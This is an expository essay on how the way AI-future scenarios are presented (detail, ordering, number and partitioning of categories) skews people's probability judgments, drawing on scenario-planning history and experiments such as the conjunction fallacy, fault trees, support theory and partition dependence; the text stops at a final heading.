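# How the structure of presented scenarios biases probability judgments about AI futures

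## Scenarios, probabilities and what counts as a distortion

A scenario describes one way the future could go, usually as a story or a snapshot at some date. Companies, governments and research groups often describe the future of AI through a scenario set, which is a few named scenarios presented together in some order. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff and several other groups how likely they thought scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress were. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 writes literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student. In the rapid one, it surpasses all freelance software engineers and can write Pulitzer-quality books.

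Suppose a respondent puts the probability of rapid progress at 30%. That figure partly reflects what she knows about AI, but it may also reflect how the scenarios were presented. She read three scenarios rather than five, the rapid one came last, and it included a memorable detail about prize-winning books. If a different presentation would have led her to answer 15%, then anyone who quotes the 30% as her view of the future is partly reporting an effect of the presentation.

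### What scenarios are for

Most people who write scenarios do not mean them as forecasts. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) assembles a shared definition from more than 400 full and partial ones in the planning literature. Under this definition, scenarios are stories about the future and the outside forces at work in it, and they come in sets of meaningful alternatives. They should be possible and plausible, but they need not be likely.

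The practice grew out of planning for nuclear war. In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military, began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. The writer Leo Rosten suggested calling them scenarios, according to strategy+business' *The man who saw the future*. Kahn used them to convince the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, and he insisted that they were hypothetical. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) traces the method's spread to business, where planners from General Electric and the oil company Shell sought Kahn out. The General Electric team wrote four futures for the American consumer market and attached rough probabilities to them. Pierre Wack's team at Shell attached none, which became the standard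 approach.

Wack objected that forecasts usually assume tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail when a company most needs them. In *Scenarios* (1985), he argues that the planner's real target is the manager's picture of the world. Shell's reputation for having foreseen the 1973 oil crisis did much to spread scenario planning, though *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on the company's scenario archives, finds a good deal of myth-making in how Wack and his successors told that story. In *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005), Shell economists Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani call the accuracy of scenarios secondary to identifying the forces at work.

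Governments now use AI scenarios in a similar way. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five futures to test their policies against. The likelihood of each future is outside the document's scope.

### Why many planners refuse probabilities

Some of the reasons for not assigning probabilities to scenarios are practical. A probability makes a scenario look like a prediction, and managers may then prepare only for the most probable one, even though an unlikely scenario can be the most threatening. Teams can also agree far more easily on which scenarios are plausible than on how probable each one is. Millett reports all of these objections, along with the usual advice to treat every scenario as equally likely.

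A deeper objection is that probabilities presuppose a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and nobody can list developments that nobody has yet imagined. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, in *Borrowing from Keynes’ A Treatise on Probability*, explain that Shell avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s for this reason. They also point out that the same probability can rest on very different amounts of evidence. A spectator who has watched two evenly matched tennis players for years may give each a 50% chance of winning, and so may a spectator who has never heard of either. The first spectator knows much more, and many people would bet on a match they understood but decline to bet on one they didn't.

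These are decent reasons for not printing a probability beside each scenario, but readers can still form their own. Millett, who worked on more than 100 scenario projects, mostly with a method that used explicit probabilities, observed that teams and executives drift towards the scenarios they find most interesting, which tend to reflect company culture and wishful thinking. Calling scenarios "equally likely" is also a statement about probability, and it is easily misread. Wright and Goodwin point out in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* that each detailed scenario combines the outcomes of many separate uncertainties, so its chance of coming true as written is infinitesimal. If four scenarios each had a 0.01% chance, a manager who took "equally likely" to mean 25% each would overestimate their probabilities by a factor of 2,500.

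The misreading comes from confusing plausibility with probability. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) counts a scenario as sufficiently plausible when there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". A scenario either meets that threshold or doesn't, whereas probability comes in degrees. Double six is a plausible roll of two dice, for example, but its probability is 1 in 36. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014) argues that the old division between the two ideas has been unproductive for the field. Still, they can move in opposite directions. When a planner adds a cause to link two events, the story becomes easier to believe but cannot become more probable.

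### Two rules of probability

That last claim follows from the conjunction rule: two things together cannot be more probable than either one alone. One of the 1972 scenarios from Wack's team at Shell supposed that oil would stay plentiful. The planners nicknamed it "three miracles" because it needed three very unlikely things to happen at once. For the first miracle, Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% in each oil province separately, but saw only a very small chance of finding it in all of them. If there were three provinces and the finds were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. The chance would be higher if success in one province made success in the others more likely, perhaps because one new drilling technique worked everywhere. But it could not exceed 30%, because all three searches can succeed only if the first one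 does.

AI scenarios have the same structure. Karger and colleagues' scenarios cover research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. A reader might think rapid progress in research is 70% likely, and give each further field a 70% chance of keeping up if the ones before it have done so. Each step seems likely, but the probability of all five together is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

A partition divides all possible outcomes into categories that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Under the sum rule, the probabilities of those categories must add up to 100%. For example, the longest software job that AI can finish unaided at the end of 2030 might be one that would take a person under one day, from one day up to five, or five days or more. Probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% for these categories would satisfy the rule. If someone instead answers 35%, 50% and 30%, the total is 115%, so at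 least one answer is too high, though the total doesn't show which one.

Redrawing the categories therefore cannot increase the total probability. If a researcher splits the top category into "five days to a month" and "over a month", the probabilities of the two new categories must add up to the original 30%. A list that does not cover every possibility needs a residual category, "anything else".

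### Why three stories are rarely a partition

The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios cover very little, although their labels sound exhaustive. In each scenario, all five fields progress at the same speed. If each field could progress at any of the three speeds, there would be 3⁵ = 243 combinations, of which the scenarios describe three. A world with superb software agents and clumsy robots, for example, fits none of the scenarios.

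Karger and colleagues recognized this difficulty. They told respondents that progress might be slow in some capabilities and faster in others, and asked them to select the scenario that best represented their views "on balance". This best-fit instruction produces something close to a partition, because respondents assign every future to the nearest scenario, including futures slower than "slow". But it also changes what the probabilities mean. A 30% answer for "rapid" is the chance that "rapid" will be the closest match, which includes many worlds where some of the listed feats never happen. The chance of the full scenario is lower, possibly much lower. Respondents also have to decide for themselves where "moderate" ends and "rapid" begins.

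A single scale from slow to rapid can also confuse when a technology arrives with how quickly it is adopted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that these do not lie on one spectrum, since a person can expect the technology to arrive soon but spread slowly through the economy. Karger and colleagues told respondents that their scenarios described capabilities and not adoption, so anyone who missed that instruction would have been answering a different question.

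The British scenarios fail to form a partition for other reasons. The Government Office for Science states that the five futures are not mutually exclusive, that one could turn into another, and that they do not exhaust the possibilities. For the original 2023 set, its team took the 32 combinations of five uncertainties with two extremes each and discarded the incoherent ones until 13 remained. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, without regard to likelihood. The scenarios also assume no policy intervention by the UK government, so any probability for one of them would be conditional on that assumption, even though the exercise aims to prompt intervention. A reader who assigned probabilities to these five could reach a total above 100% because of the overlaps, or below it because of the gaps, without making a mistake.

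### Four features of presentation

People who worry that scenarios bias judgment often have different things in mind, and the standard for a good answer differs with each.

Adding detail to a story should lower its probability or leave it unchanged. Wright and Goodwin describe the opposite tendency, in which people who imagine a chain of events, each causing the next, judge the whole chain likelier than the probabilities of its separate events allow. Dividing a group of outcomes into more categories should not change the group's total probability.

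The order and labels of scenarios should affect a reader's probability judgments only if they carry information, which they sometimes do. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, part of a forecasting textbook, gives "best", "middle" and "worst" as the usual set, and a reader could reasonably suspect that the authors expect the middle one. Giving that scenario more probability is sensible if the authors do expect it and know the subject, but not if they only wanted an evenly spread set, because the label then carries no information about likelihood.

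Omissions from a scenario set can also distort judgment. Wright and Goodwin observe that a planner who never thinks of a threat has in effect given it a probability of zero. They also show that the method can cause omissions. Employees of a British defence company sometimes proposed scenarios with meteor strikes, but the usual procedure builds stories from causes already visible in the present, which excludes events without such causes. Their other example is a scenario set in which economic growth runs from –1% to 4%, although nothing guarantees that growth will stay inside that range.

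Real scenario sets rarely differ in only one of these respects. Expanding a set from three scenarios to five adds categories, changes which scenario is in the middle, and leaves fewer outcomes uncovered. Comparing two published sets therefore cannot isolate the cause of a difference in probability judgments, but an experiment that changes one feature and holds the rest constant can.

### Three ways to show a distortion

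The most direct evidence of distortion is a set of answers that breaks a rule of probability. If someone gives 25% to a full scenario and 15% to a single event in it, her answers conflict, because a scenario can't be more likely than an event it contains. Spotting this requires no knowledge of AI. Coherent answers can still be distorted, though. Answers of 33%, 33% and 34% for three scenarios add up to 100%, but they may reflect only the number of scenarios presented.

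A randomised comparison can detect distortions that a coherence check misses. A researcher randomly assigns people to two formats, for example the same three scenarios ordered from slow to rapid for one group and from rapid to slow for the other. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the order, even when every individual's answers are coherent. The difference does not show which group is nearer the truth, and it counts as distortion only if both formats ask about the same event. Adding a fourth scenario, "explosive", to a best-fit question changes what "rapid" covers. Some futures that were closest to "rapid" are now closest to "explosive", so the probability given to "rapid" should fall.

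Accuracy matters most to anyone making plans, and it is the hardest of the three to check. A forecaster is well calibrated when about 30% of the things she calls 30% likely happen, which takes many forecasts to establish. The year 2030 will happen only once, so if rapid progress arrives, a person who gave it 20% may still have judged the evidence well. Wright and Goodwin note that nobody can assess calibration for unique events, because there are no past cases, and so biases go unrecognised. Even a clearly wrong forecast would not show that the format was at fault, because ignorance about AI also produces wrong forecasts. To show that, a researcher would have to find that one format led to worse forecasts than another.

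Most AI surveys show every respondent the same scenarios in the same way, so researchers can't compare answers across formats. They also can't yet check the answers against outcomes, which are years off. They can still check whether the answers are coherent, but the survey form can prevent even that. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey that required experts to spread their probabilities over several possible impacts of advanced AI. The form displayed a running total, in green at 100% and in red otherwise. An expert whose first estimates added up to 130% could trim them before submitting, and the published results would not show the change. This is a reasonable way to collect usable answers, but it means that a total of 100% is little evidence about whether the format shaped them. Unless such a survey also asks about the separate parts of its scenarios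 and gets conflicting answers, evidence of distortion has to come from experiments done elsewhere.

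## Detailed forecasts rated as more likely than simpler ones

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether forecasters obey the conjunction rule when the question contains no reminder of it. They asked 115 attendees at the Second International Congress on Forecasting, held in Istanbul in July 1982, to estimate the chances of some events in the coming year. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work.

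One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely at some point in 1983. The other group judged the same suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. Nobody saw both versions. Everyone used the same nine-point scale, which ran from less than 0.01% up to 50% or more. The first group's average was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%. (These are geometric means, which stop a handful of large answers from swamping many tiny ones.)

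A suspension that comes with an invasion is still a suspension, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. The inconsistency is worse than the ratio of 3.4 suggests, because relations could have broken down for other reasons. If forecasters thought that half of all possible breakdowns would involve an invasion of Poland, then 0.47% for that half implies 0.94% for a breakdown of any kind, nearly seven times the first group's estimate.

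Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with a question about oil and with one about a flood, which they gave to students at the University of British Columbia.

| Outcome | Added cause | Who judged | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break in US-Soviet relations | Russian invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% drop in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
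| Flood that drowns over 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

All of these probabilities are small. Mentioning an invasion of Poland more than tripled the estimate, from 0.14% to 0.47%, but added only a third of a percentage point. We can't tell from these figures how much an extra cause would change a forecast of 30%. The two countries kept up relations throughout 1983, but that doesn't show which group in Istanbul was more accurate, because both estimates made a break very unlikely.

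### When people can see both statements

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none could notice a conflict. In their most famous problem, Tversky and Kahneman showed each person both statements. They described Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. Tversky and Kahneman call this the conjunction fallacy when a person compares the statements directly, and a conjunction error when it appears only between groups, as in Istanbul.

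Training helped less than the researchers expected. When the two statements appeared in a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science at Stanford ranked "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller". Practising physicians made the same mistake in 91% of their rankings of symptoms, judging a common symptom plus a rare one to be more likely than the rare one alone. Statistical education made a clear difference only when the comparison was obvious. When 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated just the two statements, only 36% rated the longer one as more likely.

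### What a cause adds to a story

When Tversky and Kahneman introduced Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, without the description, almost everyone ranked the statements correctly. The description makes people think of a feminist, and "feminist bank teller" fits that image better than "bank teller" does. Tversky and Kahneman call this representativeness, meaning how well an outcome matches a person's model of whatever produced it. Students who ranked the statements by resemblance to Linda put them in nearly the same order as students who ranked them by probability.

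The Polish item differs slightly in that an invasion gives relations a reason to break down. To isolate the effect of such a link, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether Mr. F, a random participant in a health survey of adult men, was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight percent wrongly chose the second. Another version removed the link between age and heart attack by making the man over 55 an unrelated Mr. G. The separate probabilities stayed the same, but the error rate fell to 29%.

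Adding a motive can also make an act seem more likely. One group of students considered whether a businessman under police investigation had killed an employee, and 23% ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict. Another group considered whether he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, and 50% ranked that as more likely than drug addiction. According to Tversky and Kahneman, a motive makes an act seem more likely when it explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have come to mind unprompted. They suspect that the oil item had a weaker effect because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices.

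People may also start from an easier question. When asked how likely it is that Russia will invade and relations will be broken off, a forecaster may naturally consider how likely a break would be if Russia invaded. That probability is much higher than the probability of both events, and Tversky and Kahneman propose that it unintentionally raises the forecaster's final estimate.

In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) proposed that people judge an event's probability by how easily they can imagine the situation leading to it. They suggested that how plausible a scenario seems depends much more on its weakest link than on the number of links, and that adding intermediate steps can make an ending seem more likely when the route to it was not obvious. But each uncertain link lowers the probability of the whole scenario, so forecasters should be more wary of long chains of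 individually reasonable steps than they usually are. Kahneman and Tversky also expected people to favour dramatic turning points and to underrate outcomes that arrive through slow, incremental change. They acknowledged that research on these hypotheses was lacking.

Some of the error may have nothing to do with stories. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), 29 students learned the contents of several boxes of marbles by watching repeated draws, then estimated the chance of drawing particular marbles from two boxes at once. Their estimates for these pairs were on average 18 percentage points too high. Further practice barely reduced the excess, but memory aids for the separate probabilities did reduce it. Most participants behaved as if they were taking a weighted average of the two probabilities, with more weight on the lower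 one, instead of multiplying them. If the chances are 50% and 80%, multiplying gives 40%, whereas an average with 80% of the weight on the lower number gives 56%, which is higher than the chance of the less likely draw alone.

The gap between averaging and multiplying the probabilities grows as a scenario gains more parts. In the five-part scenario of rapid AI progress, each part had a 70% chance, so someone who averaged them would estimate 70%, while multiplying them gave about 17%.

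Averaging cannot be the whole explanation, because an average never exceeds the larger of its parts. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a college runner, 48% ranked the combination of a fast second half-mile and a mile under four minutes as more likely than either event considered separately. It is impossible to say how much averaging contributed to the result for the Polish item, because neither group judged the invasion by itself.

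How easy a story is to picture also depends on the reader. In *Imagining the Future*, Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2024) study how people judge risks they have hardly any experience of. They mention the arrival of AI as an example, but their data are about other risks. In surveys of 4,525 Americans in 2020, people who had recently been in hospital for something other than COVID estimated on average that COVID killed 11.8% of those who caught it, compared with 7.9% among people who had not. Scientific estimates at the time were about 0.68%. Bordalo and colleagues argue that people imagine an unfamiliar event using whatever memories resemble it. In their experiment on cyberattacks, prompting people to recall an experience raised their estimates more when the experience resembled an attack. If they are right, the same AI scenario could seem more likely to one reader than to another because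 of experiences that have little to do with AI.

### Imagining an outcome without any new detail

The detailed statements in these experiments contained more events than the simple ones. In other studies, all participants answer the same question, and only what they do beforehand differs.

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined a Carter victory thought it was more likely than students who imagined a Ford victory did. Some students also had to explain the result they had imagined, but their predictions did not differ from the others'. In a second experiment, students who imagined a good season for a champion college football team were more likely to predict a major bowl invitation than students who imagined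 a bad season, but the effect did not appear in their predictions of the team's record.

In earlier studies, people thought an outcome more likely after explaining it. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) recounts a 1977 study in which people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have, say, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. The effect appeared even though they knew the event was hypothetical. In a 1983 study, people who had explained social theories were still more confident in them a week later.

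Derek Koehler's review of this literature, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), attributes the effect to a step shared by explaining and imagining, in which a person temporarily treats the possibility as true and asks how well it accounts for the evidence. While doing this, the person searches for and weighs evidence differently and neglects the alternatives. On this account, any task that requires treating a possibility as true will raise confidence in it. Reading a present-tense description of what AI does in 2030 seems to be a mild version of such a task, but this is an inference. None of these experiments used an AI scenario, and reading a paragraph takes less effort than writing an explanation.

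The effect weakens when people explain a second outcome as well as the first. Earlier researchers had mostly asked people to explain the opposite outcome, but Hirt and Markman found that any alternative worked if it was plausible. Participants who explained two outcomes went on to consider others on their own. A set of three believable scenarios should therefore distort judgment less than a single scenario, but a token alternative that readers dismiss at once may give little protection.

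Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, link the direction of the effect to how easily people can form the image. Struggling to picture an illness can make it seem less likely. A dense technical scenario might therefore lower a reader's estimate, while one that is easy to picture would raise it.

Other evidence suggests that considering alternatives may be a weaker remedy. In *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) showed students pairs of words and asked what percentage of people, on hearing one word, would respond with the other. The true average was 9.4%, but the students' average guess was 49.6%. The researchers think that naming an outcome draws attention to whatever in the situation favours it, so several competing outcomes can each look likely in turn. Support theory,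 Tversky and Koehler's 1994 general account of judged probability, was already built around how an event's description brings evidence for it to mind. Getting people to consider other outcomes did little to reduce the inflation. Word associations are very different from geopolitics, and Hirt and Markman had participants construct an explanation of the alternative, which may be why their method worked better. Still, people who read a list of rival futures may not weigh them against each other.

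### Misreadings, frequencies and new information

The Linda problem has drawn much criticism, and its fame is not evidence that people often make the mistake. *Yet Another Look at the Heuristics and Biases Approach*, a handbook chapter, remarks that many of Tversky and Kahneman's problems persuade because readers find them so easy to imagine, which would partly explain their success by the simulation heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman concede that they designed their problems to elicit errors, and that the results don't show how common such errors are.

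The most familiar objection is that people misread the shorter statement. Next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement", it may sound as if it means a bank teller who is not a feminist, and someone who reads it that way makes no logical error by ranking it lower. To prevent this reading, Tversky and Kahneman changed the shorter statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement. The longer statement was still rated higher by 57%, down from 82% with the original wording, so misreading may account for part of the effect. It seems to have played little part in the medical problems. When asked how they had understood a single symptom, 60 of 62 physicians said they took it to be one of the patient's symptoms, not necessarily the only one.

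The objection does not apply to the Istanbul study. The forecasters who judged a break in relations never saw the statement about Poland, so they could not have contrasted the two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes this point in a 2007 blog post, *Conjunction Fallacy*.

Other critics object to asking about the probability of a single case at all. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1994 that people reason better about frequencies because our ancestors had to work with them. According to a reader's summary beneath Yudkowsky's post, only 13% of participants made the error when Gigerenzer rewrote the task as a question about frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman had earlier found a similar effect. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55, 65% of students gave the second group the higher figure.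 When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% did. The rate fell to 11% when students also first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

These large improvements count against any claim that people cannot grasp the conjunction rule. The changes probably work by making it clear that one group of men is part of the other. A forecaster who sees only one version of a scenario has no second group to compare, so rewording the question as a count would not by itself reveal the conflict. A forecast about a single year, such as 1983, also has no set of cases to count. Surveys should therefore ask about the parts of a scenario as well as the whole. Even when the question used percentages, asking about the men over 55 first cut the error rate from 65% to 31%.

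The detail may have taught the Istanbul forecasters something, which could excuse their ratings. Suppose one person hears only that 8,633 is not prime, and gives that a 60% chance of being true. Another hears that it is not prime because it equals 89 times 97, checks the multiplication, and gives the claim nearly 100%. The second person rates a more detailed claim higher, but neither has reasoned badly. A forecaster who had not thought of Poland as a route to a diplomatic break might likewise learn of it from the question. The group that saw the simpler version would then have made the mistake, by overlooking a danger, and its figure would be less sensible than the one the detailed version produced.

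This could explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. It fits the weaker result for oil, where the cause was already obvious. However, people already knew that older men have more heart attacks when they read the question about Mr. F, and Carroll's students learned nothing new about Carter by imagining his victory, yet their judgments still shifted. Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, so nearly all professional forecasters must have known about the danger there, although they may not have connected it with diplomatic relations.

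Tversky and Kahneman did not ask the second group how likely a break in relations of any kind was, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. A forecaster who learns of a new route to a break should raise her estimate for any break, and that estimate should be at least as high as the one for the detailed version. An AI survey could ask for both estimates. If respondents have learned something from a detailed account of AI automating its own research, they should then rate the outcome by any route at least as likely as the full story.

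### Forecasts of global risks

Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* was an early application of this research to catastrophes. It describes the Istanbul experiment and another in which business students about to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. They offered more for narrower coverage, with averages of $17.19 for the flight home alone, $13.90 for both flights, and $7.44 for the entire trip, flights included.

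Yudkowsky fears that societies will show the same bias when they spend on protection. People might pay more for diplomacy to prevent a nanotechnological war started by China than for a defence against nanotechnological attack from any source, although the defence covers more possibilities. Measures that make humanity harder to wipe out by any means would be worth more still, and he cites his companion chapter on AI as describing a possible source of such general protection. He offers no experiment on AI forecasts, so applying his point to a long story with specific dates, such as *AI 2027*, means extrapolating from experiments on other subjects, such as the Linda and Poland questions.

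Detail can exaggerate people's sense of safety as well as their sense of danger. Yudkowsky imagines someone who dismisses nanotechnological war because they expect a UN commission to develop the technology first, prevent its spread until a shield exists, build a shield that stops every accident and attack, and keep all this going indefinitely. Each added step makes the forecast sound better thought out but less likely to come true, since every step has to go right.

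People make the reverse error with dangers that have many possible causes, and underestimate them. They tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. Seven independent events with a 90% chance each have a 48% chance of all happening, while seven with a 10% chance each have a 52% chance of at least one happening. Yudkowsky argues that human extinction in the next century is like the second case, because any of the risks in the book could cause it, including AI, and so could something that none of its contributors foresaw. Such a forecast is hard to picture, and he admits that it makes for "an awkward and unpoetic-sounding prophecy".

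## How dividing up the possibilities changes their judged probabilities

When an event can happen in many ways, people rarely think of all of them, and a list of causes can affect which ones they think of. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment on this that they published two years earlier. They gave students a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, for a car that won't start.

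The full tree had six branches and a seventh category, "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each category, and their answers had to add up to 100. Two other groups did the same with trees missing three of the six branches. The researchers warned every group that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility.

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
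|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "All other" plus removed branches, by the full tree's figures | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Removing a branch from the tree doesn't make that fault less likely, so the probability assigned to the removed branches should have moved to "all other problems". With the first pruned tree, that category should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. The students answered almost as if the missing faults never happened. If you delete those faults from the full tree's figures and scale the rest up to 100%, the battery gets 43.2%, exactly the students' estimate, and "all other problems"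 gets 12.8%, close to their 14%.

In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. An incomplete list can therefore lower the estimated probability of the whole event, as well as shift probability between its causes.

The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, and judged them almost as insensitive to the omissions as everyone else. The mechanics may have done somewhat better than that. They gave "all other problems" 6% with the full tree and 21.5% with the first pruned tree, when it should have risen to 44.1%. They moved about 41% of the omitted branches' probability to "all other problems", compared with 16% for the students. But the two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics, so the difference from the students could be due to chance.

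Forgetting is only one possible explanation. Someone who finds no branch for ignition might count an ignition fault as a battery problem, so their larger figure for the battery would not be a mistake, because the category has become broader. People might also trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, call these three explanations availability, ambiguity and credibility, and designed an experiment to separate them. Ambiguity alone cannot explain the second result above, because counting ignition faults as battery problems would not make starting failures seem rarer overall.

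### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler gave a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, a number for how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging it. The judged probability that a hypothesis H is true, rather than its alternative A, is

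P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s(H) and s(A) are the support for each. If a person's support for rapid AI progress is 1 and her support for everything else is 3, she will judge rapid progress to be 25% likely.

Unpacking a description means replacing it with a list of the specific ways it could happen. Support theory assumes that this can increase support but never reduce it. If H₁ and H₂ are the two ways in which H could happen, then

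s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

The first inequality is that a list has at least as much support as the general description. The list may remind people of cases they had overlooked, or make cases they already had in mind more prominent. In a 1997 study by Rottenstreich and Tversky, people gave a higher probability to death from "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" than to death from "homicide", although every homicide is one or the other. The study also found that people thought a trial was more likely to end without a guilty verdict when the question mentioned a not guilty verdict or a hung jury, probably because many of them had not thought of a hung jury. The second inequality is that the parts have at least as much support in total when people assess them one at a time as when they assess the list.

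This explains how a set of answers can add up to more than 100%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that slow, moderate and rapid progress each have a support of 1 when named, but that any two of them have a combined support of only 1.5 when grouped as "anything else". A person who judges each scenario against "anything else" will answer 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, all three times, for a total of 120%. Judgments like these are called subadditive because the probabilities of the parts add up to more than the probability of the whole. If she instead sees the other two scenarios named each time and gives each its full support, she will answer 1/3 every time, for a total of 100%.

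With only two hypotheses, the formula makes the answers add up to exactly 100%, because each hypothesis is the other's alternative. *Support Theory* confirmed both patterns in experiments. It also found less subadditivity when people judged frequencies, just as Tversky and Kahneman's students made fewer conjunction errors when they answered with a number of men out of 100.

The assumption that unpacking never reduces support turned out to be too strong. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) recounts an earlier finding that students thought "death from a natural cause" more likely than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause", which means the same thing. In the paper's own experiment, 162 students in Britain and the United States judged statements about people such as Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old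 who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated how likely Sarah was to hate "some types of pets". For others, the phrase began with a typical example, "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or an untypical one, "horses or some other types of pets".

Across seven such statements, the average estimate was 56.2 out of 100 without an example, 57.3 with a typical example and 44.6 with an untypical one. Students who had only memorised a word list that included "horses" before answering gave about 55, so having the untypical case in mind did not lower estimates unless the question included it.

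Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that a general description already makes people imagine typical cases, so naming one of those adds nothing. Naming an untypical case brings in one with little support, and people may average that support with the support for the other cases instead of adding it. In a related experiment, people found more support for Linda being a journalist than for her being "a journalist or a realtor", although the second covers more possibilities. There were only seven statements, and the effects were less consistent across statements than across students. But even Rottenstreich and Tversky found the predicted increase in only two of the three cases where they looked for it.

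The effect of a longer description is therefore hard to predict for AI scenarios. Listing several familiar routes to rapid progress might make such progress seem more likely, but starting the list with a strange route might make it seem less likely.

### The pull towards equal shares

A question can also change people's answers without naming anything they had overlooked. In 2003 Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, and others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both questions are about the same event, but the first suggests two possibilities (Sunday is hottest or it isn't) and the second suggests seven, one for each day. A person who knows nothing about the weather might start from 1/2 for the first question and 1/7 for the second. These starting points are called ignorance priors,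 and they give every category the same probability. The resulting shift in people's answers is called partition dependence.

*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) collects the original results. In a study with three questions of this kind, 49% of answers exactly matched an equal split across the longer list of possibilities when the wording suggested that list, compared with 19% when the wording suggested only two possibilities. The effect persisted when people had information about the case. After reading part of a recommendation letter, people judged a job applicant's chance of success. The median estimate was 40% when the question suggested that the applicant would either succeed or fail, and 23% when it suggested a field of competing candidates.

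The original studies used small groups of 20 to 74 people, so Ding and Feldman repeated four of the five studies with 603 Americans online. They published their plan and criteria for success in advance. They found partition dependence again in most of the probability questions, including the one about the job applicant, but the effects were weaker. One of the three original questions gave no consistent result, and neither did a study in which people chose between two options for a possible real reward. In the original version of that study, 23% took the riskier option when the wording suggested two possibilities, and 11% when it suggested many. There is now better evidence that wording changes the probabilities people state than that it changes what they choose.

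Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, examined the lists of categories that professional analysts use when they interview experts. In five studies, they found partition dependence both for separate events and for quantities divided into ranges. The result for ranges matters for AI forecasting, where questions often use ranges of years or task lengths. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis, who collect such probabilities professionally, were susceptible. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every category an equal probability, then adjust too little towards what they believe.

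They also argue that earlier explanations of the fault-tree results, such as forgetting and ambiguous categories, cannot fully account for partition dependence. The question about Sunday illustrates why, since people don't forget that a week has other days.

### How one belief can produce three answers

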